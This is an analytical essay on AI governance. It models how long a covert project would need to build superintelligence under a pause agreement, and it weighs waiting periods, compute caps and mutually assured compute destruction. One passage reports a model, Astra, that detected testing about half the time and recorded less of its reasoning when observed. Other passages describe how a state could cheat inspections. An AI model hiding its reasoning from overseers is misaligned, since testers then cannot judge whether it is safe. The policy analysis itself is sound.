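Even that may make the agreement look too safe. Forecasts of takeoff speed, such as Davidson and Houlden's, usually describe what happens inside one leading company, which has only part of the world's research compute. The AI Futures Project expects a competent covert project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, which would make it only about 11 times slower than they were. The table shows how long the project would need under both assumptions.

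| Unrestrained takeoff | 200 times less compute | 200 times less, 38% leaked | 30 times less compute | 30 times less, 38% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 years | 130 years | 54 years | 34 years |
| 1 year | 41 years | 25 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 3 months | 10 years | 6 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 weeks | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 7 months | 5 months |

If takeoff takes five years, a ten-year pause is safe in every column. If it takes a few weeks, the pause is unsafe in every column, and only early detection could preserve the agreement. The one-year case depends on details that nobody knows well. With 30 times less compute, the covert project finishes a year after the pause ends if nothing leaks, but three years before it ends if 38% leaks. Stolen weights would also be far more dangerous, because going from TED-AI to superintelligence, which otherwise takes two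 months, would take the project less than two years, well within the holding period.

A smaller exponent would also help the project, because having fewer chips would slow it less. Davidson and Houlden's equation implies an exponent of 0.6, which would make the project 24 times slower with 200 times less compute, and 8 times slower with 30 times less. In the second case, a one-year takeoff would stretch to about eight years, so it would still finish within a ten-year pause, even without leaks.

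All these figures are based on how long takeoff would last with the chips that exist when the agreement begins. If legal developers then built a hundred times as many, an unrestrained takeoff would last about two weeks instead of a year. The covert project would not speed up, because it would have the same chips as before. It would be about 1,000 times slower than the frontier, so its takeoff would still last about 40 years. A takeoff shortened to a few weeks by a growing stockpile is therefore a danger if the agreement breaks down, but it does not help a covert project that has no access to the stockpile.

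However, a larger global stock of chips would give a covert project more to divert. If the stock grew a hundredfold from 200 million H100e, a second diversion of 500,000 H100e would be one 40,000th of the total. As the stock grew, inspectors would have to account for a larger share of it to rule out a project of a given size.

A covert project would slow down as its chips failed if it couldn't replace them. The sceptic in the discussion understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use. Suppose the number of working chips halves every five years. In ten years, the project would do only as much work as it could have done in 6.4 years at its original speed, and the threshold in the original example would fall from three months to less than two. Even in an endless pause, it would never do more than about ten years' worth of work at that speed. Preventing later chip diversions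 could therefore matter as much as finding every chip at the start.

### The scenario's cheating branch

In the branch where China cheats, the covert project appears to reach TED-AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. A reader who worked out these dates was baffled and asked why the project would need more than ten years. The pause takes full effect in 2030, when an unrestrained race would have been about a year from superintelligence, and total research transparency would let the project see nearly every new algorithm.

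The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it, though the delay also depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks.

The illustration supports the reply, at least on the rough size of the delay. With 200 times less compute, one year of work takes 41 years, or 25 with a 38% leak. The branch's estimate of about 14 years is more pessimistic than either. Using the exponent of 0.6 with the same leak gives 15 years, almost the same as the branch's estimate. The reader's intuition would be right only if compute had much less effect on the speed of research, or if the project had many more chips. Comparing the project with a single leading company is one way to conclude that it has many more chips.

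The covert project in this branch has half the median number of chips and finishes in 2044, but the scenario puts the chance of a covert project reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. One co-author puts the chance that a project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%. With more luck or a faster takeoff, a project could finish many years before 2044.

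The reader also worried that the United States would have given up its lead by the time the pause ended. The reply was that by 2040 both sides would be very confident that no covert project existed, because they would have better lie detectors and ways of verifying what AI systems are doing without exposing private information. Reliable lie detectors would help a great deal, since inspectors could question the officials and engineers who would have to know about a large covert project. The group is less sure about detection without the new technology, but still thinks it very likely that someone would detect a project of this size.

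Lie detectors that became reliable in the late 2030s could expose a covert project that was due to finish in 2044. In the few-week case, a project that began in 2030 would have finished by about 2032, before the detectors were reliable. Plan A's confidence about 2040 therefore depends partly on takeoff being slow enough for lie detection to improve before a covert project finishes.

### A method that needs few chips

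Everything so far assumes that a project with few chips makes slow progress. A commenter on the announcement thought researchers would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under total research transparency, they would then publish it. The commenter cited Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it to build superintelligence.

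The human brain is one reason to take this seriously. A reader estimated that a brain needs about one petaFLOP per second (a quadrillion calculations per second), roughly what a single H100 chip can do. By that estimate, the covert branch's 500,000 H100e already have enough computing power to run about 500,000 brain-like systems, but the project lacks an algorithm that uses the chips as efficiently as a brain would.

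A smaller discovery could also do harm. In the original example, a published method that made each of the project's chips as useful as ten would speed it up fivefold. A one-year takeoff would then take the project eight years instead of 41, which would fit within a ten-year pause. This would be true even if the method helped legal developers just as much, because the agreement would still hold them at the milestone.

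A member of the AI Futures Project replied that sudden advances that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, so finding one is probably hard. The member would worry more if they saw reason to think that far more effort would go into the search under Plan A than before. Another commenter discounted the danger because they estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

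The historical record supports a low probability of such a discovery in any one year. But there is reason to expect more research effort under Plan A than in the past, because for about five years the world would have huge numbers of AIs as capable as its best scientists. Regulators would try to keep these AIs away from dangerous research, and their success would depend on how well they could recognise it. A pause also gives rare discoveries more time to happen. A discovery with a 1% chance each year has almost a 10% chance over ten years.

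The commenter proposed making it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Only researchers with security clearance would have access to it, and the United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though it was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

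Another participant raised a more basic objection to the remedy. If officials from both countries saw the discovery, both governments would know how to build superintelligence on a few hidden chips, and neither could tell whether the other was doing it. The commenter agreed that this would still be very bad news, and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery. Once such a method existed, counting chips would no longer protect the agreement, however slow takeoff had seemed when governments signed it.

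## What a longer wait at the milestone gains and costs

Whether an extra year at the milestone is worth its risks depends on how much safety research gets done in that year and how quickly such agreements weaken.

### What the time buys

One of Plan A's co-authors thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes might take hundreds or even thousands of years of human-speed research on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. No treaty will last that long, so AIs would have to do nearly all the work. To fit 500 years of research into a five-year holding period, they would have to advance the field 100 times as fast as people do.

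Davidson and Houlden's growth equation gives a rough idea of whether that is possible. It describes research that makes AI more capable, but safety research also needs experiments and may slow down for the same reasons. The 15-fold speed-up in their example would fit 75 years of research into five. With 100 times as many chips, used both for experiments and for running more AI researchers, the equation gives a further speed-up of about 16-fold, or about 1,200 years of research in five. Doubling the length of the hold would only double these amounts, so the ability of the AIs and the number of chips matter more than a few extra years.

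Some of the work would still go at human speed, because the AIs doing the research might be untrustworthy and people would have to check their results before relying on them. A pause of a few months would leave little time for this checking.

A wait at a low level of capability achieves much less. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If safety research got the same boost, five years at the level of late 2026 would yield about as much research as ten years without AI help, and some of it would be on systems unlike the ones that later became dangerous. However, weaker AIs are easier to contain and less able to sabotage the research. Together, these points favour waiting at the highest level at which people can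 still control the AIs, but nobody knows where that level is.

Waiting also makes the safety tax easier to bear. Suppose a method that people can monitor doubles the time each step of research takes. The last stretch from TED-AI to superintelligence, two months in the scenario's default trajectory, would then take four. A company with a lead of a few weeks couldn't spare the two extra months, but the parties to a five-year hold could.

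The same co-author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% with a well-run ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A, 50% with a ten-year slowdown under a uniform compute cap, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgements, not the output of a model. By these estimates, the uniform cap adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and running the slowdown well adds another 45. The co-author thinks a naive slowdown is probably better than none, but far from certain to go well.

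### The yearly risk of failure

Two other estimates from the same team help gauge the risks of waiting. Another co-author puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously decays in its first ten years at about 50%. The earlier estimate, a chance of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, covers all of Plan A, which also lasts about ten years. If each risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is about 7% for breakdown and about 2% for being overtaken by a covert project. The table applies these rates to other pause lengths, and its last column treats the two risks as independent.

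| Pause length | Breakdown or serious decay | Covert project overtakes | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 2% | 91% |
| 5 years | 29% | 11% | 63% |
| 10 years | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 years | 75% | 36% | 16% |

Adding a five-year hold to a five-year slowdown therefore cuts the chance that the agreement is still intact from 63% to 40%. Some proposals would need an agreement to last much longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until it could be developed safely, which might take decades. At the rates in the table, such a treaty would have about a one-in-six chance of lasting twenty years, though its different terms could make it more or less stable than Plan A.

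A constant rate is almost certainly wrong for covert projects. A project with few chips needs years to make much progress, so the risk starts near zero and rises as the earliest date it could finish approaches. If lie detectors and other inspection methods improve, the risk may then fall, and extending the pause from ten years to twenty might add far less than the 16 points in the table.

Arms control offers some evidence about the risk of breakdown. A constant 7% a year means that half of all agreements fail within ten years. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. The Atlantic Council (2026) calls it a "hollow shell" from February 2023, when Russia suspended it, until it expired three years later. Counted up to the suspension, it lasted about 13 years, which is in line with the estimate. But treaties also tend to fail together. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms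 race* (2026) describes how the two countries have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years as global tensions grew. The yearly risk probably stays low while relations are good and jumps when they worsen.

The yearly risk of breakdown could also fall as an agreement ages, because fragile agreements fail early and sturdy ones remain. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be fragile, with a 20% yearly risk of breakdown, or sturdy, with a 1% risk. The chance of breakdown is still about half within ten years, but within twenty years it is 59%, rather than the 75% that a constant yearly risk would give. A government whose agreement had lasted a decade could then extend it at lower risk. But the temptation to break a deal is probably greatest during the hold, when a party that resumed development might be only two months from superintelligence.

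These risks make the overall chance of a great future lower than the 95% estimate, which assumes the slowdown follows the path in the scenario. If the agreement has a 40% chance of lasting ten years, and failure leaves the world with the same 20% chance of a great future as no slowdown, the overall chance is about 50% for Plan A and 32% for a uniform cap with the same risk of failure. If failure always led to disaster, the figures would be 38% and 20%, and the uniform cap would be no better than racing.

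Similar arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. Suppose superintelligence would go well with 80% probability if built today, but with 20% probability if built after the agreement failed. Another year of waiting carries about a 9% chance of that 60-point drop, which lowers the probability of success by about five points on average. The parties should wait only if a year of safety research would raise it by more than that. Research might well do so early in the hold, but it has less left to add as the probability of success approaches 100%.

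### Bostrom's argument about timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a different drawback of waiting, that people die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 620 million in ten years, and superintelligence might prevent some of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during a risky operation but will die without it. In this analysis, he considers only the interests of people already alive.

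In the simplest version, humanity builds superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is very large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

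Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, so waiting another year makes sense while the fall in risk outweighs the deaths that year. With a starting risk of 50% and the same life expectancies, the best wait is about nine years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It is only about four years if research removes half, because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes only 2% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately, because the risk falls too slowly to justify the deaths. Across most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is under ten years. It gets longer if people value the near future more than the distant future, and usually shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

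Bostrom's basic model leaves out the risk that a treaty collapses. If a treaty has the 9% yearly chance of failing used above, and failure means launching at the original 50% risk, the best wait in the first example drops from about nine years to a little over four. This somewhat understates the value of waiting, since safety research done before a collapse would still be useful afterwards. Still, it suggests that a fragile treaty can be a stronger reason to keep a wait short than the deaths Bostrom counts.

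Two considerations favour longer waits. First, someone who also cares about future generations would accept far more delay. Bostrom found in earlier work that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Second, AI at the milestone could already do medical research, so although people would keep dying during the wait, the death rate might fall. Economic growth also still roughly doubles every year in Plan A's slowdown, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

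For many of the model's cases, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the paper defines loosely) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Plan A also places its pause late, but it takes about five years to reach the milestone and then pauses there for another five. Bostrom would probably consider both stages too long, and he warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

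### One long pause or several shorter ones

A single late hold works only if AI does not become seriously dangerous before the milestone. For example, an AI might learn to break into almost any computer system well before it matched top experts at everything else. Governments could instead spread the delay over several critical levels of capability, slowing progress through each. Researchers could then study each kind of system as it appeared, and misjudging one level would not waste the whole delay. But more of the delay would happen while AIs are less useful for safety research. Plan A compromises by letting capability rise slowly for several years before the hold begins.

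One way to spread the delay is to layer restrictions on companies. A hard limit on total research compute would guard against dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse. Below that limit, a progressive tax on research compute would address harms that grow gradually and that society needs time to adapt to. A cap on the size of individual training runs would make the other rules harder to evade. Regulators could tighten or loosen each measure as evidence came in, which they could not do with a fixed six-month pause.

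Other proposals tie the delay to specific thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest that governments first define when automated AI research would pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move resources away from the most dangerous research if AI crosses that threshold. But they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours checkpoints, where developers would need evidence that a model at a certain level had specific safety properties before they could advance or deploy it.

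Checkpoints rely on tests to tell whether a model is safe, but current tests often can't. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. Partly because of problems like this, the AI Futures Project prefers limits on research compute, which auditors can measure without judging whether a model is safe.

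### The short waits of late 2026

The waits that companies have adopted are weeks long. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed a legal speed limit. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

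Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

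The AI Futures Project has modelled how much these measures would slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates. If companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improved model from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would gain only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

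*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait in turn, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep working with the previous model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's policy would gain only 84 days, even assuming six generations and no progress during the waits.

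A waiting period slows AI more, and so gains more time, when each new model is a big improvement on the last. Suppose a new model would triple the pace of research. In a 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one could have done in 20 days, so the wait delays research by 40 days. If the new model sped up research by only 10%, the same wait would delay it by about five days.

The table below shows roughly how much time each measure would add to the three takeoff cases. The estimates for the waits assume that takeoff consists of six model generations, each doubling the pace of research, and that work continues with the best model already cleared for use. The estimates for the cap, which limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, are based on the 2.8-fold slowdown in Larsen and Dean's example.

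| Unrestrained takeoff | Added by 14-day waits | Added by 60-day waits | Added by 15% compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 weeks | 5 months | 9 years |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 4 months | 21 months |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |

In the one-year case, the figures for the waits are close to Gould and Bostock's. A 60-day wait lengthens a five-year takeoff by only 8% but triples the length of a three-week one. The compute cap multiplies the length of any takeoff, so it adds the most time when takeoff is slow. Even with both measures in force, a three-week takeoff would last only about four months.

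A wait of a few months late in takeoff can still be valuable. Four months with AIs that speed up safety research 15-fold would produce five years' worth of research, compared with eight months' worth at the twofold speed-up METR found. In a fast takeoff, companies would have no time to recruit people or build secure data centres before the wait, so they would have to be ready to use it as soon as it began.

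Larsen and Dean estimate that the 15% cap would delay the start of the intelligence explosion by one year, whereas the table shows how much longer takeoff would last. To make the cap enforceable, they want companies to log every job run on their chips and sort them by purpose. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes AI more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made AI safer. Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement such as Plan A or a full halt.

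Competition limits how long any one company or country can wait. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, but 80,000 Hours points out that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

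Countries can wait a little longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would leave China with less to copy, so ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' compute or methods to use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. The United States might therefore be able to wait some months on its own. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

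## Raising capability by compute or by algorithms

AI could keep improving during an agreement with China through either more compute or better algorithms. If the agreement failed, the compute route would leave the world with far more chips, while the algorithm route would leave it with better algorithms to run on the chips it already had.

### The case for more chips

Chips are easier to control than ideas because few companies can make them and they are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten notes that the supply chain's companies and factories are all in the United States, China or countries that one of the two can pressure. The two governments could order the companies to sell only to licensed customers, then send inspectors to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in giant data centres and sales records would help find the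 others. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Kokotajlo explained how the monitoring would work. New chips would go into two kinds of data centre. Data centres that serve customers would have slow connections between chips, which would make training very inefficient, and customers' questions would stay as private as they are now. In data centres for research and training, inspectors from several countries would make sure that companies logged and published what they did.

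Extra chips also let the parties use safer designs, such as models that reason in readable text, even if those designs need more compute for the same ability (the "safety tax"). Davidson, the compute route's main critic, accepts that this is a large advantage. With 100 times as many chips, the parties could use a method that needed 100 times as much compute, whereas with a fixed stock the same method would leave them with much weaker AI.

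The harder task is restraining algorithms while the number of chips grows. Plan A relies partly on incentives. Companies that have to publish their research can't profit much from a better algorithm, so they have less reason to look for one. Plan A also needs regulators to keep dangerous methods out of use. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a group thinks it could build AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice and debate in public whether to allow it. The method would be very valuable, but safety checks done before a model's release would be of little use if the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. Publication lets everyone see the danger, but it also makes the method available to any covert project.

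Other cases would be less obvious. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. A lenient regulator approves it. Academics then suspect that the AI has also become smarter, although benchmarks don't show it. American officials have to investigate while also handling complaints about biased models and data centres that harm fish, among other things.

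More chips would also make better algorithms easier to find, as Forethought argues in its notes on scale-dependence. One example is the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. The MIT paper on algorithmic progress treated it as a fixed twofold gain. Two other papers estimate a sevenfold gain in runs of 10^22 operations and a 20-fold gain in runs of 10^20. Their estimates differ, but both papers find that the gain grows with scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume an even closer link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model of the length of task AI can complete, spending on compute drives progress in algorithms, so slower growth in chips also slows algorithmic progress.

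If the link between compute and algorithmic progress is strong, the compute route partly defeats itself, because the chips that make restraint practical also speed up the algorithmic progress that regulators are trying to slow. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (July 2026) lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow that progress, and adds that governments may need to limit total compute instead if the effect is small.

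### What a breakdown would leave behind

Davidson's name for the overhang comes from an analogy in his Forethought essay. A city stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have without them.

In Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and then 1.3- to 2-fold a year. From these rates, Davidson estimates that the stock would be about 1,000 times its 2030 size when the hold begins in 2035. By 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times faster under the five-times rule. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the compute would make takeoff about three times faster and 100 times the compute about ten times faster. Even then, if that pattern continued, a takeoff that would otherwise take a year would last less than four days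 in 2040, leaving little time for diplomacy.

Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods and must publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to start a takeoff. Davidson fears that this would make the aftermath of the pause dangerous and the pause itself unstable, because each of them would have a reason to go first if any one could reach superintelligence within a week.

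The damage from an overhang depends on how dangerous takeoff would have been without it. Davidson points out that if an unrestrained takeoff already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if scarce compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff and the risk was only 10%, the extra chips could create a new danger.

This may explain much of the disagreement. For someone who sees only a 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown, the earlier estimates put Plan A's chance at about 50%, or 38% if every failure led to disaster, so the overhang could lower it by at most 12 percentage points. For someone who shares the other estimates but thinks an unrestrained takeoff has a 90% chance of going well, Plan A's chance is 92% if a failed agreement leaves the world no worse off, and 38% if the overhang makes every failure disastrous. An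 optimist about AI should therefore fear the overhang much more than a pessimist does, and might prefer racing over a compute route that lacks a reliable way to remove the chips.

One reviewer of Plan A doubts that speed is a major cause of the danger. The reviewer thinks the outcome depends more on how well people understand alignment when takeoff starts, and that understanding would grow during the agreement. Companies also have some choice about how fast to go. This is a reasonable argument against treating every late breakdown as a disaster. It is less convincing for a breakdown in 2033, when the stock of chips would already have grown a hundredfold but AIs as able as top experts would not yet have begun their years of safety research.

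The overhang could be dangerous even if no takeoff is near. A commenter on a repost of the Forethought essay thinks that today's language models learn deep new skills too slowly to start a takeoff, but that they finance an enormous expansion in chips. Those chips would be available to whoever eventually discovers a method that learns faster.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each power could destroy the other's new chips if the agreement failed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites it as the reply to Davidson and notes that another critic, Curt Tigges, also worries about the overhang. Kokotajlo calls it a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk.

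The arrangement has five steps:

1. Each country keeps a reserve of chips, known as "cold storage", that matches what it had before the deal.
2. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China. China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States.
3. The American chips work only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and the Chinese chips need the same from the United States.
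4. If one country detects a violation, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres. The owner can also destroy them itself as it withdraws.
5. Both countries go back to their reserves.

One co-author explains the locations by what could go wrong if a country's data centres were far from its rival. The two countries might fight over them, the owner might manage to defend them, or the rival might decide that an attack was not worth it and leave them alone. In Mongolia, the United States could not defend its data centres against China, so its best option would be to destroy them as it left, without any need for missile strikes. The same co-author suggests adding useful but fairly safe things to the reserves over time, such as models built with expensive safety methods and chips that can run only those models. Each country would then lose less when the rest was destroyed.

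A country that kept its chip factories could also quickly replace lost data centres, and robots could rebuild lost factories. Plan A therefore confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones within easy reach of the rival's weapons.

### Whether the threat would work

Davidson sees three difficulties, and the first is detecting a violation soon enough. In the scenario's default trajectory, getting from TED-AI to superintelligence takes two months. With the chips of 2035, it would take about half a day under the five-times rule, or two days under Kokotajlo's lower guess. Steps that more chips can't speed up might add another day. An inspection system that took a week to confirm a violation would be too slow.

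In Davidson's account, a country planning to cheat would first tamper with the inspection equipment, then start a secret takeoff and keep copying the resulting weights and algorithms to a safe place. Even if its data centres were destroyed halfway through, those copies would give it a head start in the race to rebuild. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the inspections. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but concedes this is tricky because people who want to strengthen the inspections need to study the same weaknesses.

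Plan A's constant publication of research makes cheating harder to hide. Inspectors would notice at once if a data centre stopped reporting, so a cheater would have to produce convincing false records while its chips did something else. A reader on Forethought's site thinks good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson raises. It would expose this kind of cheating, but it would not make anyone able or willing to respond.

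Destroying the chips in time is also difficult. A violator might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, and could disrupt its rival's forces while flying in troops to defend its own data centres. Locating the data centres in Mongolia and Canada makes them harder to defend, and Davidson would also ban each country's military from the area around its own data centres.

The location of data centres is a weaker safeguard once a third power catches up. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. To stop a European takeoff, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, but China might instead cooperate with Europe on the takeoff. Plan A aims for frontier companies in many countries, so this problem would grow as the plan succeeded.

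Davidson worries most about whether governments would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would discourage a government from enforcing the agreement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. It could avoid that loss by joining the race instead. Enforcement would also mean destroying factories and robots, which might make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of an economy. New leaders might also care less about the dangers of AI than those who signed the deal, and even a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

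The temptation to race instead may be weaker than this suggests. If takeoff lasts two days and China discovers it after one, China has almost no chance of catching up. Destroying the chips would stretch the remaining day to something like a month, leaving some time to negotiate or find another way to stop the United States. Even a government that cared only about winning would have some reason to destroy them. But it would have to recognize this within hours and accept losing much of its economy.

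Davidson suggests removing the hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible but false alarms much more dangerous. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there would be almost a 10% chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within ten years.

The arrangement works only if detection, destruction and the decision to act all succeed. If each had an 80% chance of success, the arrangement would work only about half the time. A 90% chance overall would require about 97% for each. Since no country has tried anything similar, confidence that high would be hard to justify before the chips were built.

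### The balance between the United States and China

Plan A would also change who was likely to win a race. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China has 20% and other countries have 45%. The reserves are split in the same proportions as compute was before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest. Destroying all compute outside the reserves would therefore leave the United States with ten times as many chips as China, up from less than twice as many. Under the five-times rule, the United States would advance about 1.5 times as fast as China with the chips of 2040, but five times as fast with only the reserves. This gives China another reason not to carry out the threat.

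If nobody destroys the chips, China enters the race nearly level with the United States, with the same published algorithms and greater industrial capacity. Even if both sides lose their new chips, China keeps the algorithms and probably most of the chip technology. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. Still, he believes Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, and he would like a version that better preserves the present balance.

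One aim of the AI Futures Project is to spread power among countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI will otherwise soon concentrate immense power in the United States. Having several American companies would not prevent that, since the government could nationalise them and put one person in charge of every leading system. Someone who considers an American monopoly almost as dangerous as a Chinese one will see the shift as a benefit.

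A freeze on chips would preserve the American advantage in hardware, which makes raising capability through algorithms more attractive to the United States. It would be less attractive to China, which would have to accept having about 8% of the world's compute for as long as the freeze lasted. The United States might have to share algorithms or give up some of its chips to get China to agree.

### The case for better algorithms on the same chips

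The main advantage of the algorithm route is that AI capabilities would rise less suddenly if the agreement broke down. If governments held chips at their 2030 level and the agreement failed in 2040, developers would start racing with the 2030 level of chips. Better algorithms would have brought AI closer to superintelligence, but progress from there would not be hundreds of times faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute could address Davidson's concern and would be easier to enforce.

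Scale-dependence strengthens this case, because it makes limits on compute last longer. The draft treaty to prevent premature superintelligence proposed limiting training runs to 10^24 operations, but assumed that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit could do after five years what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Forethought considers that rate too high when runs can't grow. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, as in the MIT paper, the factor after five years would be only about 25. Slower progress would reduce the need for the treaty's ban on research into algorithms, which even its proponents call controversial.

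However, a freeze on chips would not prevent takeoff in Davidson and Houlden's model if r is above 1, because AIs could improve their own software faster and faster on a constant stock of chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such a takeoff cannot happen, because algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. If they are right, a freeze would slow all AI progress and governments would need few other rules. But if r is above 1, governments would also have to restrict AI research that uses existing chips.

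Limiting research compute is the most practical way to slow takeoff. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would slow takeoff about sixfold, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, stretching a one-year takeoff to ten years would require a cut of about 19-fold (13- to 69-fold across the interval). The company in Larsen and Dean's example, which spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, would have to cut that share to roughly 3%. If the agreement broke down, the company could return the rest of its chips to research, but takeoff would then be no faster than before the agreement.

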